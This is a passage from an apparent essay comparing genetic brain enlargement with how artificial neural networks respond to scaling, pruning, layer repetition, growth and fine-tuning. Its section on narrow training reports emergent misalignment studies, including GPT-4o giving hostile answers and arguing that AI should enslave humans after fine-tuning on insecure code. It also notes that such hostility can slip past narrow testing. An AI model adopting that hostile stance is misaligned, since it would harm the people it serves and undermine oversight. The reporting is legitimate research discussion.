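Editing, unlike selection, also requires knowing which variants cause the effect. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants are usually passed on together. If five variants are inherited together, a study can show that the stretch matters without showing which of the five is responsible. An embryo chosen for its score has the whole stretch, including the right variant, but an editor who changes one of the five at random has only a one in five chance of having any effect. Statistical methods can improve those odds, but one critic of *How to Make Superbabies* guessed that about two thirds of the apparent effects would still not be causal. In the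 simple model, 300 edits would then add 15 points instead of 45.

### Additive effects and tuned parts

Brain parts could be closely tuned to one another even though geneticists can predict intelligence about as well as they do by simply adding up the effects of variants. With close tuning, we might expect a variant that enlarged one part to help some people and harm others, depending on the rest of their brains. But suppose, in the toy formula, that *x* and *y*, the sizes of the two parts, vary independently among people by about 5%, and that *k*, the tightness of the tuning, is 2. A purely additive model then explains about 96% of the differences in performance, because hardly anyone's parts are badly mismatched, even though doubling *x* alone still does harm.

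Additivity within the present range rules out very tight tuning. If *k* were 20 in the same example, the additive model would explain only about a fifth of the differences. Additivity also fits the way natural selection works on common variants. Each generation reshuffles them, so a variant spreads only if it does well alongside many different combinations of others.

Many small edits may also cause much less mismatch than one large change. Suppose that 300 edits each enlarge either *x* or *y*, chosen at random, by the same small step. The parts would end up about 17 steps apart, compared with 300 if every edit enlarged *x*. Because the penalty depends on the square of the gap, it would be 300 times smaller on average. This resembles Hanson's proposal to enlarge everything together, although nobody has planned the proportions. An editor who chose only the strongest variants might lose some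 of this protection, because several of them could affect the same part. Spreading the edits also doesn't prevent overshooting, because edits that all push one setting the same way don't cancel out.

Supporters of enhancement disagree about how far to go. In one online discussion, a participant who had read the experiments on mice with extra neurons advised against pushing any gene's activity beyond the normal human range. This participant thought disordered brain growth was a greater danger than lack of space, because an infant's skull can stretch to fit a growing brain, but was willing to give an embryo the best known version of every intelligence gene. In the simple model, that embryo would have 20,000 favourable copies, putting it 141 standard deviations above the mean. Each gene would be within the normal range, but the combination would be far outside it, which is the risk described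 in the tuning argument.

Another participant expected that to go badly, listing poor blood flow, brain cancer and a build-up of waste among the possible problems. This person would stop at about seven standard deviations, an IQ of around 205, reasoning that people at six have existed and one more should be a short step. Genetically, it would probably be a much longer step, because people with extreme scores have usually been lucky in their upbringing and development as well as in their genes. If genes account for half the variation, someone six standard deviations above the mean would have, on average, about 300 extra favourable copies, whereas reaching seven by editing alone would take about 700.

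## Training larger artificial networks

Nobody has raised a child with hundreds of genetic edits, but engineers routinely train artificial neural networks far larger than any before them. They choose a network's size first and then train all its parts together, so no part is tuned to work with smaller versions of the others. If extra size can help at all, it should therefore help in these networks.

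### Parameters, training and loss

A neural network consists of simple units that send numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network's parameters are its weights and a few similar adjustable numbers. A parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron, so a network's parameter count is not comparable to an animal's neuron count.

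A large language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights start out random. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. The learning rate controls the size of these adjustments.

Loss measures how poor the predictions are. If the network gave the correct token a probability of *p*, the loss is −ln *p*. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30, and 20% gives 1.61. Researchers usually report the average loss on text outside the training data.

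### The scaling law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI found that loss falls along a regular curve as engineers add parameters, training text or computation. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of scaling laws to the enormous range over which they hold, which lets engineers use cheap small networks to predict how an expensive large one will perform.

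Kaplan and others recommended using most of any extra computation to make the network larger. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they concluded that the best number of parameters grows as the 0.73 power of computation and the best amount of training text as the 0.27 power. An engineer with 100 times the computation would therefore make the network about 29 times as large but use only about 3.5 times as much text.

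In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind trained over 400 networks and concluded instead that a network's size and the amount of text it learns from should grow at the same rate. With 100 times the computation, both should be ten times as large. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed Gopher, which used the same computation but had 280 billion parameters and learned from a quarter as much text.

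Hoffmann and others also fitted this formula to their results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited number of parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite network and finite text.

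The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The old constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio that Chinchilla used. The corrected formula is

*L* = 1.817 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366

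The table applies it to a network with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text.

| Network | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| Twice the parameters | 0.281 | 0.356 | 2.454 |
| Twice the text | 0.357 | 0.276 | 2.450 |
| Twice as much of both | 0.281 | 0.276 | 2.374 |
| Ten times as much of both | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
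| Unlimited parameters, same text | 0 | 0.356 | 2.173 |

Doubling a network's parameters alone gives about half the benefit of doubling both its parameters and its training text. A network ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would do better than even a network of unlimited size trained on the original text. This matters for brains because a child with a larger brain would still have only one childhood of experience to learn from.

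However, a larger network needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss. Under the formula, a network with two billion parameters needs about 11.7 billion tokens to reach the loss that the original network reached with 20 billion.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) points out that the formula assumes size and text do not interact. Unlike the toy formula for brains, this one has no mismatch penalty. A network too large for its text wastes computation, but its extra parameters do not raise the loss.

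The formula is an approximation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that more flexible statistical methods fit Hoffmann's data better, although they implied a similar split of computation between network size and amount of training text. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents are not universal and that even the shape of the formula may be an artefact of how researchers fit it. The formula is more reliable for a network somewhat larger than those already trained than for one a million times larger.

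### Proportions, and why engineers retune

An engineer can enlarge a network by adding units to each layer, which makes it wider, or by adding layers, which makes it deeper. Kaplan and others found that a network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Artificial networks can therefore perform about equally well with very different ratios of width to depth when all their parts learn together.

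But in the example above, 3% would be about 0.076, as much as the network gained from having twice the parameters. An engineer who chose poor proportions could lose most of the benefit of doubling them.

The learning rate depends more directly on size. Many language models learn by a method that changes each weight by roughly the same amount at every step. Suppose a unit adds up signals of strength 1 from 1,000 others. If one step raises each weight by 0.0001, the unit's total rises by 0.1. In a network ten times as wide, the same step raises the total by 1, which may be enough to make learning unstable. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth brings the change back to 0.1.

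Some layers don't need this cut in learning rate. The first layer, for example, may receive the same number of inputs however wide the rest of the network becomes. A single rate then won't suit every layer.

In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others showed how to set each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that the best overall learning rate stays nearly constant as a network gets wider. Engineers can then find good settings on a small network and copy them to a large one. Yang and others tuned a network with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger network outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took about 7% as much computation as the training.

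Later researchers refined this method. In 2024 Katie Everett and others found that settings also carry over in more conventional networks if each layer has its own suitable learning rate. In 2025 Nolan Dey and others extended the method to networks that become deeper as well as wider.

A learning rate that works well in a small network can ruin the training of a large one, even when all its parts have grown in proportion. This partly supports the tuning argument, since the network is sensitive to a setting chosen for a different size. But engineers can calculate the necessary adjustment in advance. Hanson's proposal to enlarge every part of a brain by the same factor would need similar rules for everything that should not grow by that factor.

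Living neurons make some adjustments of this kind themselves. In 2016 Jérémie Barral and Alex Reyes grew neurons in dishes at different densities and found that neurons with more connections had weaker ones. Connection strength was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of connections, so a neuron with four times as many had connections about half as strong. This adjustment could help a growing brain cope with extra neurons, but the experiment used small cultures, and the mice with too many upper-layer neurons show that such adjustment can go wrong in a whole cortex.

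### What size adds beside other kinds of training

Since about 2024, developers have relied on two other ways of improving language models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training then strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers also let models use more computation when answering, so that the models can reason at length or try several solutions.

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest chat model so far. GPT-4.5 shows what a larger model could do without the new training in reasoning. The table compares it with the earlier GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering.

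| Model | Short factual questions | American school mathematics competition (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 87.3% |

The larger model did better on both tests and recalled far more facts than the small one. But training in reasoning improved performance in mathematics much more than extra size did. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the models, and it may also have trained GPT-4.5 on more or better text, so the model's gains can't all be attributed to size.

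The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning had raised the score of its 671-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% without adding any parameters. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question, the score rose to 86.7%.

Similar reinforcement learning raised the score of a model with 32 billion parameters to only 47%. This suggests that larger models may gain more from such training, though the two models had also learned from different text. DeepSeek then trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large models.

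| Parameters | Score on the mathematics competition |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% |
| 32 billion | 72.6% |

Among models that learned from the same examples, larger ones still scored much higher, although the last doubling in size added only three points. The 32-billion-parameter model also did far better when trained on these examples than when trained directly with reinforcement learning. A model may therefore need to be large to discover good methods of reasoning, even though a smaller one can learn to use them.

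More recently, scores on difficult tests have risen steeply. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions by experts in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The best model scored about 8% at first. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3 had reached 48.4% by February 2026, compared with about 90% for human experts in their own fields.

These results clearly show that artificial networks have become much more capable, but not how much of the improvement came from size, because developers also changed the training and the amount of computation.

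In theory, higher scores also don't prove deeper understanding. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* shows that a system with unlimited time could solve problems by trying every possibility, without learning anything. To solve them quickly, it must learn something about their structure. Becoming 1,024 times faster requires learning at least 10 bits of information from past data. A brain has little time and energy for exhaustive search, so enlarging it would be useful mainly if the new tissue helped it learn this structure.

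### What brains and networks may have in common

In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*, the mathematician David Mumford (2020) was struck by how little redesign the cortex and artificial neural networks seem to need as they grow. A human cortex has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse cortex, but nearly the same six layers, types of cell and links to the thalamus. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, but it learned by the same basic method of gradual adjustment as the 12-weight network Mumford likes to use to demonstrate learning. Most human organisations need radical changes to grow that much.

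Mumford's comparison is a good reason to expect that extra cortex can be useful, but it understates the other changes that come with size. Engineers retune learning rates when they enlarge a network, and larger cortices have more areas and proportionally more white matter. Natural selection had millions of years to make such adjustments in the cortex. Mumford also thought that networks would need more modular designs, with memory and feedback between levels, to reach general intelligence.

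It is less obvious why more neurons would help with an unfamiliar puzzle than why they would store more facts. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* that brains and networks have more concepts than neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several. The concepts then interfere with one another.

Suppose a network has to represent three concepts with two neurons. It can give each concept a different pattern of activity, which we can draw as three arrows on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart. When one concept is fully active, the other two each read −0.5 instead of zero, and when two are fully active, the third reads −1. A third neuron would let the network put all three arrows at right angles to each other, which would remove this interference. Alexander suggests that a brain with less interference might search for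 solutions more accurately before it loses track of the problem.

This account implies that adding neurons should help less once there is enough room for the concepts that matter. A friend whom Alexander quotes suggests that it might keep helping because a brain or network with more neurons than it strictly needs can represent the same solution in many ways, so learning is more likely to find one of them.

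*Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 review, describes a similar idea called the lottery ticket hypothesis. A large network is more likely to contain, by chance, a smaller network already suited to the task, which training then strengthens. For example, if each small network has a one-in-a-million chance of being suitable, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million independent networks is suitable, and an 86% chance with two million. The review notes that brains also start with surplus connections and remove weak ones. But brains don't start from random weights, so they may depend less on this kind of luck.

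Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), considers what a larger brain with the same basic design might do. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram suggests that a larger brain might handle many more concepts, so it could use single words for ideas that we need phrases to express. Adults can hold perhaps five to seven items in working memory, and a larger working memory would allow more deeply nested sentences, as Rodriguez and Granger also proposed.

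Wolfram expects drawbacks too. A larger vocabulary would take longer to learn, and a brain that processed more information would probably take longer to make each decision. It would still have a single stream of experience, because extra neurons alone would not let it follow several trains of thought at once.

Part of Wolfram's case is that artificial networks seem to gain new abilities suddenly as they grow past certain sizes. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and others argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score tests. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A network that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 12% of such problems. At 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. A steady improvement in reliability can therefore look like a new ability. It can also be just as useful, so a larger brain might gain a great deal from making slightly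 fewer mistakes at each step.

### Whether intelligence needs specialised parts

Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that size can't replace specialised structure. Areas of the human cortex differ in layer thickness and cell types. The primary visual cortex, for example, has a dense fourth layer that receives detailed signals, while an area that processes motion has thick fifth and sixth layers. Most large AI models instead repeat one design, the transformer, which learns which parts of its input are relevant to one another. Engineers use it for text, images and sound, after cutting the images and sound into small pieces.

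Seol compares the transformer to the hippocampus because both are good at linking items and predicting sequences. On this view, a transformer that handles every task is like a brain made entirely of hippocampus. Some large models divide their parameters among "experts", but Seol points out that these usually all have the same structure. Seol would build a system from different kinds of components, including a visual pathway, a sound module, a working memory and a module to control actions.

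Persistent errors on simple visual tasks seem to support this argument. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text.

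*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people can easily answer. Both tests deliberately use tasks that suit people better than models. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, started from questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly. The results are good evidence that the errors exist, but little evidence of how common they are in everyday use.

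Models do better than people at some other visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tested spatial judgements about scenes with moving objects. On questions that depended on a set distance, such as how many objects were nearby, people answered 71.3% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. On comparisons, such as which object was closer, people scored 87.2% and the model 94.2%. People and models answered different sets of questions, so these comparisons are rough, but they are strong evidence that transformers can make at least some spatial judgements.

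Specialised structure helps when training data are scarce. Convolutional networks, which many engineers used for images before transformers, look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, so they don't have to learn to recognise an edge separately in each position. In 2021 Alexey Dosovitskiy and others found that transformers did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on much larger collections.

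If a better structure halved *B*, the constant in the scaling law that governs the loss from finite text, it would help as much as training on 6.7 times as much text. An engineer may prefer to collect more data, but a child can't get that much more experience while growing up. Specialised structure is therefore probably more important for brains than for artificial networks. The rewired ferrets fit this view, since their auditory cortex could process vision, but less sharply than the visual cortex does.

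### Would a doubled brain take twice as long to mature?

In *From generative AI to the brain*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2025) uses scaling laws to ask why human brains did not become larger. Gros starts from the finding that the computation needed to fully train a network grows with the square of its size. Each token requires computation in proportion to the number of parameters, and a network twice as large should also learn from twice as many tokens, so doubling the network's size quadruples the computation.

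Gros assumes that an ordinary human brain takes 15 years to train, and concludes that one twice as large would take four times as long, or 60 years. But a doubled brain would also do about twice as much computation every year, because its extra neurons would all work at the same time. The calculation should therefore be

15 years × 4 (total computation) ÷ 2 (computation per year) = 30 years

The doubled brain needs twice as much experience, and experience arrives at the same rate regardless of brain size, so we again find that training takes twice as long.

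Gros also expects the larger brain to perform worse than an ordinary one for most of this time, because the performance of some networks stays almost flat before rising late in training. A person with the larger brain would be behind for the first 40 to 50 years on the 60-year estimate, or for 20 to 25 years if the same proportion applies to the 30-year estimate. Natural selection would rarely favour someone who remained behind for that long, so the delay could answer the evolutionary optimality challenge.

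However, language models do not seem to learn this way. As the scaling law predicts, a larger model needs less text than a smaller one to reach the same loss. In the earlier example, doubling the size cut the necessary text by about 41%. If brains learned similarly, a person with a doubled brain could already be ahead of everyone else at 15 and keep improving for longer, taking 30 years to make full use of the extra neurons.

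Large-brained primates tend to mature later, which fits Gros's general idea, but learning is only one possible reason. A larger brain also takes more time and energy to grow, and Mumford notes that the longest connections in the human brain do not work fully until adolescence. A modest enlargement would add little learning time. By the corrected calculation, a brain 10% larger than normal would need about 16 and a half years instead of 15.

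## Enlarging or altering a network that is already trained

The networks in the previous section learned at their full size from the start. Changing a network after training is more like operating on an adult brain, because the network's parts have already learned to work together. It is also a cleaner experiment than any operation on an animal. Engineers can change a copy of the network and give both versions the same tests, and the rest of the copy does not adjust to the change unless they train it further.

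The parts of a network also have a tested range, set by training rather than natural selection. A layer learns to handle the inputs that earlier layers send it during training, and it may handle other inputs badly.

### Why a network can lose a layer

A large language model has dozens of layers with the same structure but different weights. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, calculates an adjustment and adds it:

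new stream = old stream + adjustment

Suppose one number in the stream starts at 1.0 and three layers add 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, for a total of 1.6. Without the middle layer, the total is about 1.7 if the third layer still adds about 0.4, so later layers receive nearly their usual input. In a network without a shared stream, each layer's output replaces its input, so removing a layer gives the next one input unlike what it was trained on.

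According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Andreas Veit and others found in 2016 that image-recognition networks with a shared stream coped with losing a layer, but networks without one did not. In a similar test on a language model, only the loss of the first layer did serious damage. How much trained parts depend on one another therefore varies with the design. Brain regions have many routes between them but no single stream that every region reads and adds to, so brains may be less tolerant of losing a part than these networks are.

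Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, 2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models generally kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. But deleting or moving the first layer was disastrous, and so was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia family of models. Lad and colleagues suspect that the shared stream lets a network form many short paths whose outputs add up to the answer, so that no single path is essential.

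GPT-2 models tolerated these changes better than Pythia models. One likely reason is that GPT-2's training randomly switched off some of its activity, which would have favoured backup paths. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that testing makes a system robust over the range tested.

### Skipping and shuffling layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes to Llama 2, mostly to the 7-billion-parameter version, which has 32 layers. They left the first and last layers alone and skipped, reordered or replaced a growing number of middle layers, without retraining the model.

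Skipping more middle layers gradually lowered performance, and the pattern was similar in versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Running the middle layers in reverse or random order lowered performance less than skipping them did, so the layers were still useful when their input came from a different layer than in training.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most harm and soon reduced the model to guessing. This was much worse than skipping the same layers. Both changes removed the original layers, so the copies themselves must have caused the extra harm. Each copy adds a similar adjustment, and together they push the stream outside the range that later layers can handle.

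Mathematics and abstract reasoning usually declined first. In one example, a model with its middle layers running in parallel instead of in sequence still worked out which calculations a shopping problem required, but it multiplied $16.50 by three and got $50.50.

Tests that don't require step-by-step reasoning can miss this damage. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed up to half the layers of some models and retrained them briefly, with little loss on common question-answering tests. But Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers and found lasting damage to performance in mathematics and programming. After retraining, a Llama model kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required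 written answers.

Even retraining on the same type of problem only partly repaired the damage. On school mathematics problems, the Llama model's score fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after it lost the layers, then recovered to 51.5% with retraining. A Qwen model fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Removing one middle layer could also make a model worse at sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6, so the damage was not limited to writing long answers.

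These limits may partly reflect how little retraining the models received. However, Shrestha and colleagues also tested a model that had lost half its layers and was then retrained on about 94 billion tokens. It scored only about half as high as the original on the mathematics problems. Learning after a change can clearly help, but it doesn't guarantee a full recovery.

### Does running layers twice help?

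Repeating some layers makes a network deeper without adding new weights. *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, a March 2026 blog post by David Noel Ng, describes how repeating seven middle layers of a 72-billion-parameter model took it to the top of a public leaderboard in 2024, without further training.

Ng later tried the method on a 27-billion-parameter model with 64 layers. Repeating one middle layer raised its score for judging emotions in social situations by about 9 points out of 100, and its score for mental arithmetic by about 2. Repeating eight layers raised the two scores by about 10 and 3 points. Ng used the same questions to choose the best of nearly 400 versions and to measure these gains, so the gains are probably somewhat exaggerated.

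Other researchers found that simple repetition usually does harm. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of layers in a 2-billion-parameter model three times. The model got worse at working out what an ambiguous pronoun referred to, whichever block they chose. When they averaged the repeated results with the original one, scores on several tests rose, but by at most 1.4 points, close to the margin of error.

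*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why plain repetition fails. Suppose a number in the stream is 10 and a block of layers normally adds 2, making 12. Running the block again might make it 14, but the later layers were trained on values of about 12. Chen and colleagues instead split the change into smaller steps. The first pass adds half of the block's adjustment, taking the number to 11. If the block would now add 1.6, the second pass adds half of that, taking the number to 11.8. The second pass therefore refines the original adjustment instead of adding another of the same size.

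The table shows the results of two such half-steps in a 28-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over 16 tests.

| Layers run twice | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 points |
| 2 | +0.06 points |
| 3 | +0.21 points |
| 4 | +0.55 points |
| 6 | −0.82 points |
| 12 | −0.63 points |
| All 28 | −27.73 points |

A small change helped slightly and a drastic one was disastrous, as the toy formula for brains predicts. But the formula also predicts that harm grows steadily with the size of the change, and repeating 12 layers was no worse than repeating six.

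Repetition uses more computation, so a gain over the original model doesn't show that repetition is worthwhile. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added repetition to models and trained each one alongside an otherwise identical model without it. Repetition increased the computation per token by about 25%. The table gives average scores on two mathematics tests.

| Parameters | Without repetition | With repetition |
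|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest of the three models improved significantly. Part of its gain came from finishing answers it would otherwise have left incomplete. A simple rule that made the model stop reasoning and answer in time helped more than repetition, raising the score to 54%. When both versions used this rule, the one with repetition still scored about 2.5 points higher, even after allowing for the extra computation.

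The larger models had room to improve on harder tests, where the 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points higher than the 4-billion one, but repetition gave neither a significant gain. Sukthanker and Cameron could not explain why only the smallest model benefited. They note that models can do much better if they learn with repetition from the start. Some trained this way on 7.7 trillion tokens compete with ordinary models several times their size. Such a network can fit its parts to the new arrangement as they form, like an animal's brain during development.

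### When several changes depend on one another

In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tested six models on mathematics problems and looked for the best arrangement of layers for each problem. With their layers in the normal order, the models solved an average of 28% of the problems. When the researchers tried 100 arrangements on each problem, at least one arrangement gave the right answer for 72% of them.

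This doesn't mean the models could have scored 72%, because the researchers needed the answers to know which arrangement had worked. A model that makes 100 attempts will also get some right by luck. With five attempts, the best arrangements solved 43% of the problems, while five ordinary attempts with some randomness solved 37%. Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a small network to choose an arrangement for each problem, but its first choice was always the normal order.

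Some arrangements with at least two changes turned a wrong answer into a right one. When the researchers undid one of those changes, the answer became wrong again in 45–67% of cases, depending on the model. This is their most relevant result for the tuning argument, because it shows that changes can depend on one another, as Yudkowsky feared, but can also succeed together where one of them fails alone. The arrangements were most likely to correct answers that were already nearly right, so many of these successes may have been small nudges rather than better reasoning.

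The position of a change can also matter a lot. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports that the most useful blocks to repeat are usually three to five layers long, and that shifting a block by one layer removes the benefit. Ng's results suggest that the exact choice of block matters less, since several overlapping blocks of different lengths all helped.

### Growing a network without changing its output

Engineers can also add units in a way that leaves the network's output unchanged at first. Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens introduced a well-known method for this, Net2Net, in 2016.

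Suppose a layer has two units with activities of 3 and 2, and their outgoing weights to the next unit are 4 and 1. That unit receives

3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14

An engineer duplicates the first unit, including its incoming weights, and halves the outgoing weight of each copy. The next unit now receives

3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14

The copies have the same inputs and incoming weights, so they are always equally active, and the total for any input is the same as it was before the copying. If the engineer had copied the unit without halving the outgoing weights, the total would have risen to 26. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) used this method to widen language models.

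But exact copies add nothing new, because training would usually adjust both in the same way and they would remain identical. One solution is to split the outgoing weight unevenly, for example into 1 and 3, which still gives 14. In the simplest form of training, a unit's incoming weights change in proportion to its outgoing weight, so the second copy would change three times as fast as the first, and the two could learn different things.

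An engineer can make a network deeper in a similar way by adding a layer whose adjustment to the shared stream is zero until training changes it. *SCALE* (2025) describes another option, adding units that receive signals from the old ones but at first send none back. In each case, the old parts keep working as before while the new ones start to learn.

Depth up-scaling, which Dahyun Kim and others introduced in 2023, disrupts the network more. They made two copies of a 32-layer model, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined the shortened copies into a 48-layer model with 10.7 billion parameters. The larger model performed worse than the original at first but recovered quickly with further training.

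A change that disrupts a network more at first does not necessarily give a worse final result. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) found that widening a network initially reduced its accuracy less than deepening it did. But *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) notes that Wenyu Du and others found in 2024 that deepening gave better results after further training. Du's team made a model with 7 billion parameters by stacking copies of a smaller one. It needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a model trained from scratch reached with 300 billion.

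Researchers still use both approaches. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses Net2Net as its main baseline for widening language models. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) argues that an unchanged output is not enough to decide which widened model to train further, especially when little compute is left for training.

These methods are good evidence that a finished system can make use of new parts. But *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* found that the longer a model had already trained, the less it benefited from further training after growth. This is a little like an animal's loss of flexibility after a critical period, although the causes may be quite different.

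### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes how the network behaves without changing its size, and the effects can spread far beyond the skill the examples teach.

Altering a trained network can make it lose other skills. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a model that had learned to reason by practising the same solutions many times. Its reasoning became much less accurate after further training on several thousand everyday instructions. But the skill was still there, since training on 160 new problems restored almost all of the lost accuracy. A model that had seen a greater variety of solutions was less fragile. A network may therefore have permanently lost less than a low score soon after a change suggests.

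In 2025 Jan Betley and others further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security, so the effect depended on the apparent purpose of the code as well as the code itself.

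Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since found it in many models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. The share of its answers counted as misaligned rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The cause may be a pattern of behaviour the model had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions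 it would answer badly afterwards.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that different judges can give the same answers quite different scores, and that some tests fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also describes the cause of the effect as an open question.

Emergent misalignment is only indirect evidence for the tuning argument, because that argument predicts worse thinking. The altered models often still write fluent, coherent answers but behave differently towards people. This result is closer to another warning in the 2009 essay, that people who modified their own brains might not notice a gradual change in their goals.

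### The AI that Yudkowsky had in mind

Yudkowsky contrasted the evolved brain with an AI made of cleanly designed modules. He thought such an AI could upgrade itself a billion times in a row with a guarantee that each change was correct.

A reader of the essay doubted this because no intelligent system can predict how it would respond to everything, and because a new component that works as designed might still make the whole system worse in an unpredictable world. Yudkowsky replied that no general method can predict what every possible program will do, but programmers can choose programs they understand. We can know that 2 + 3 = 5 without being able to solve every problem in mathematics. This answers the first objection well, but not the second.

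Today's leading AI models differ from the kind of system he described. Engineers choose the number of layers and the training data, but training sets the billions of weights, and nobody specifies what each layer should do. Some layers still become specialised. According to *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), early layers matter most for retrieving information, while middle and later ones matter more for reasoning. But these roles are approximate and differ between models, so an engineer can't upgrade reasoning by replacing one well-defined part.

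Simple algebra proves that function-preserving growth leaves the network's output unchanged, which is a guarantee like the one Yudkowsky wanted. But the guarantee lasts only until training resumes, which is when the new parts begin to be useful. From then on, engineers have to rely on tests.

Developers have a large advantage over anyone who alters a living brain, because they can keep the old version and return to it if the new one fails. In the essay's scenario, people restore themselves from backups in the same way, though some kinds of madness might take time to appear. A backup helps only if someone notices the problem, and a developer who had tested Betley's model only on writing code could easily have missed its hostility towards people.
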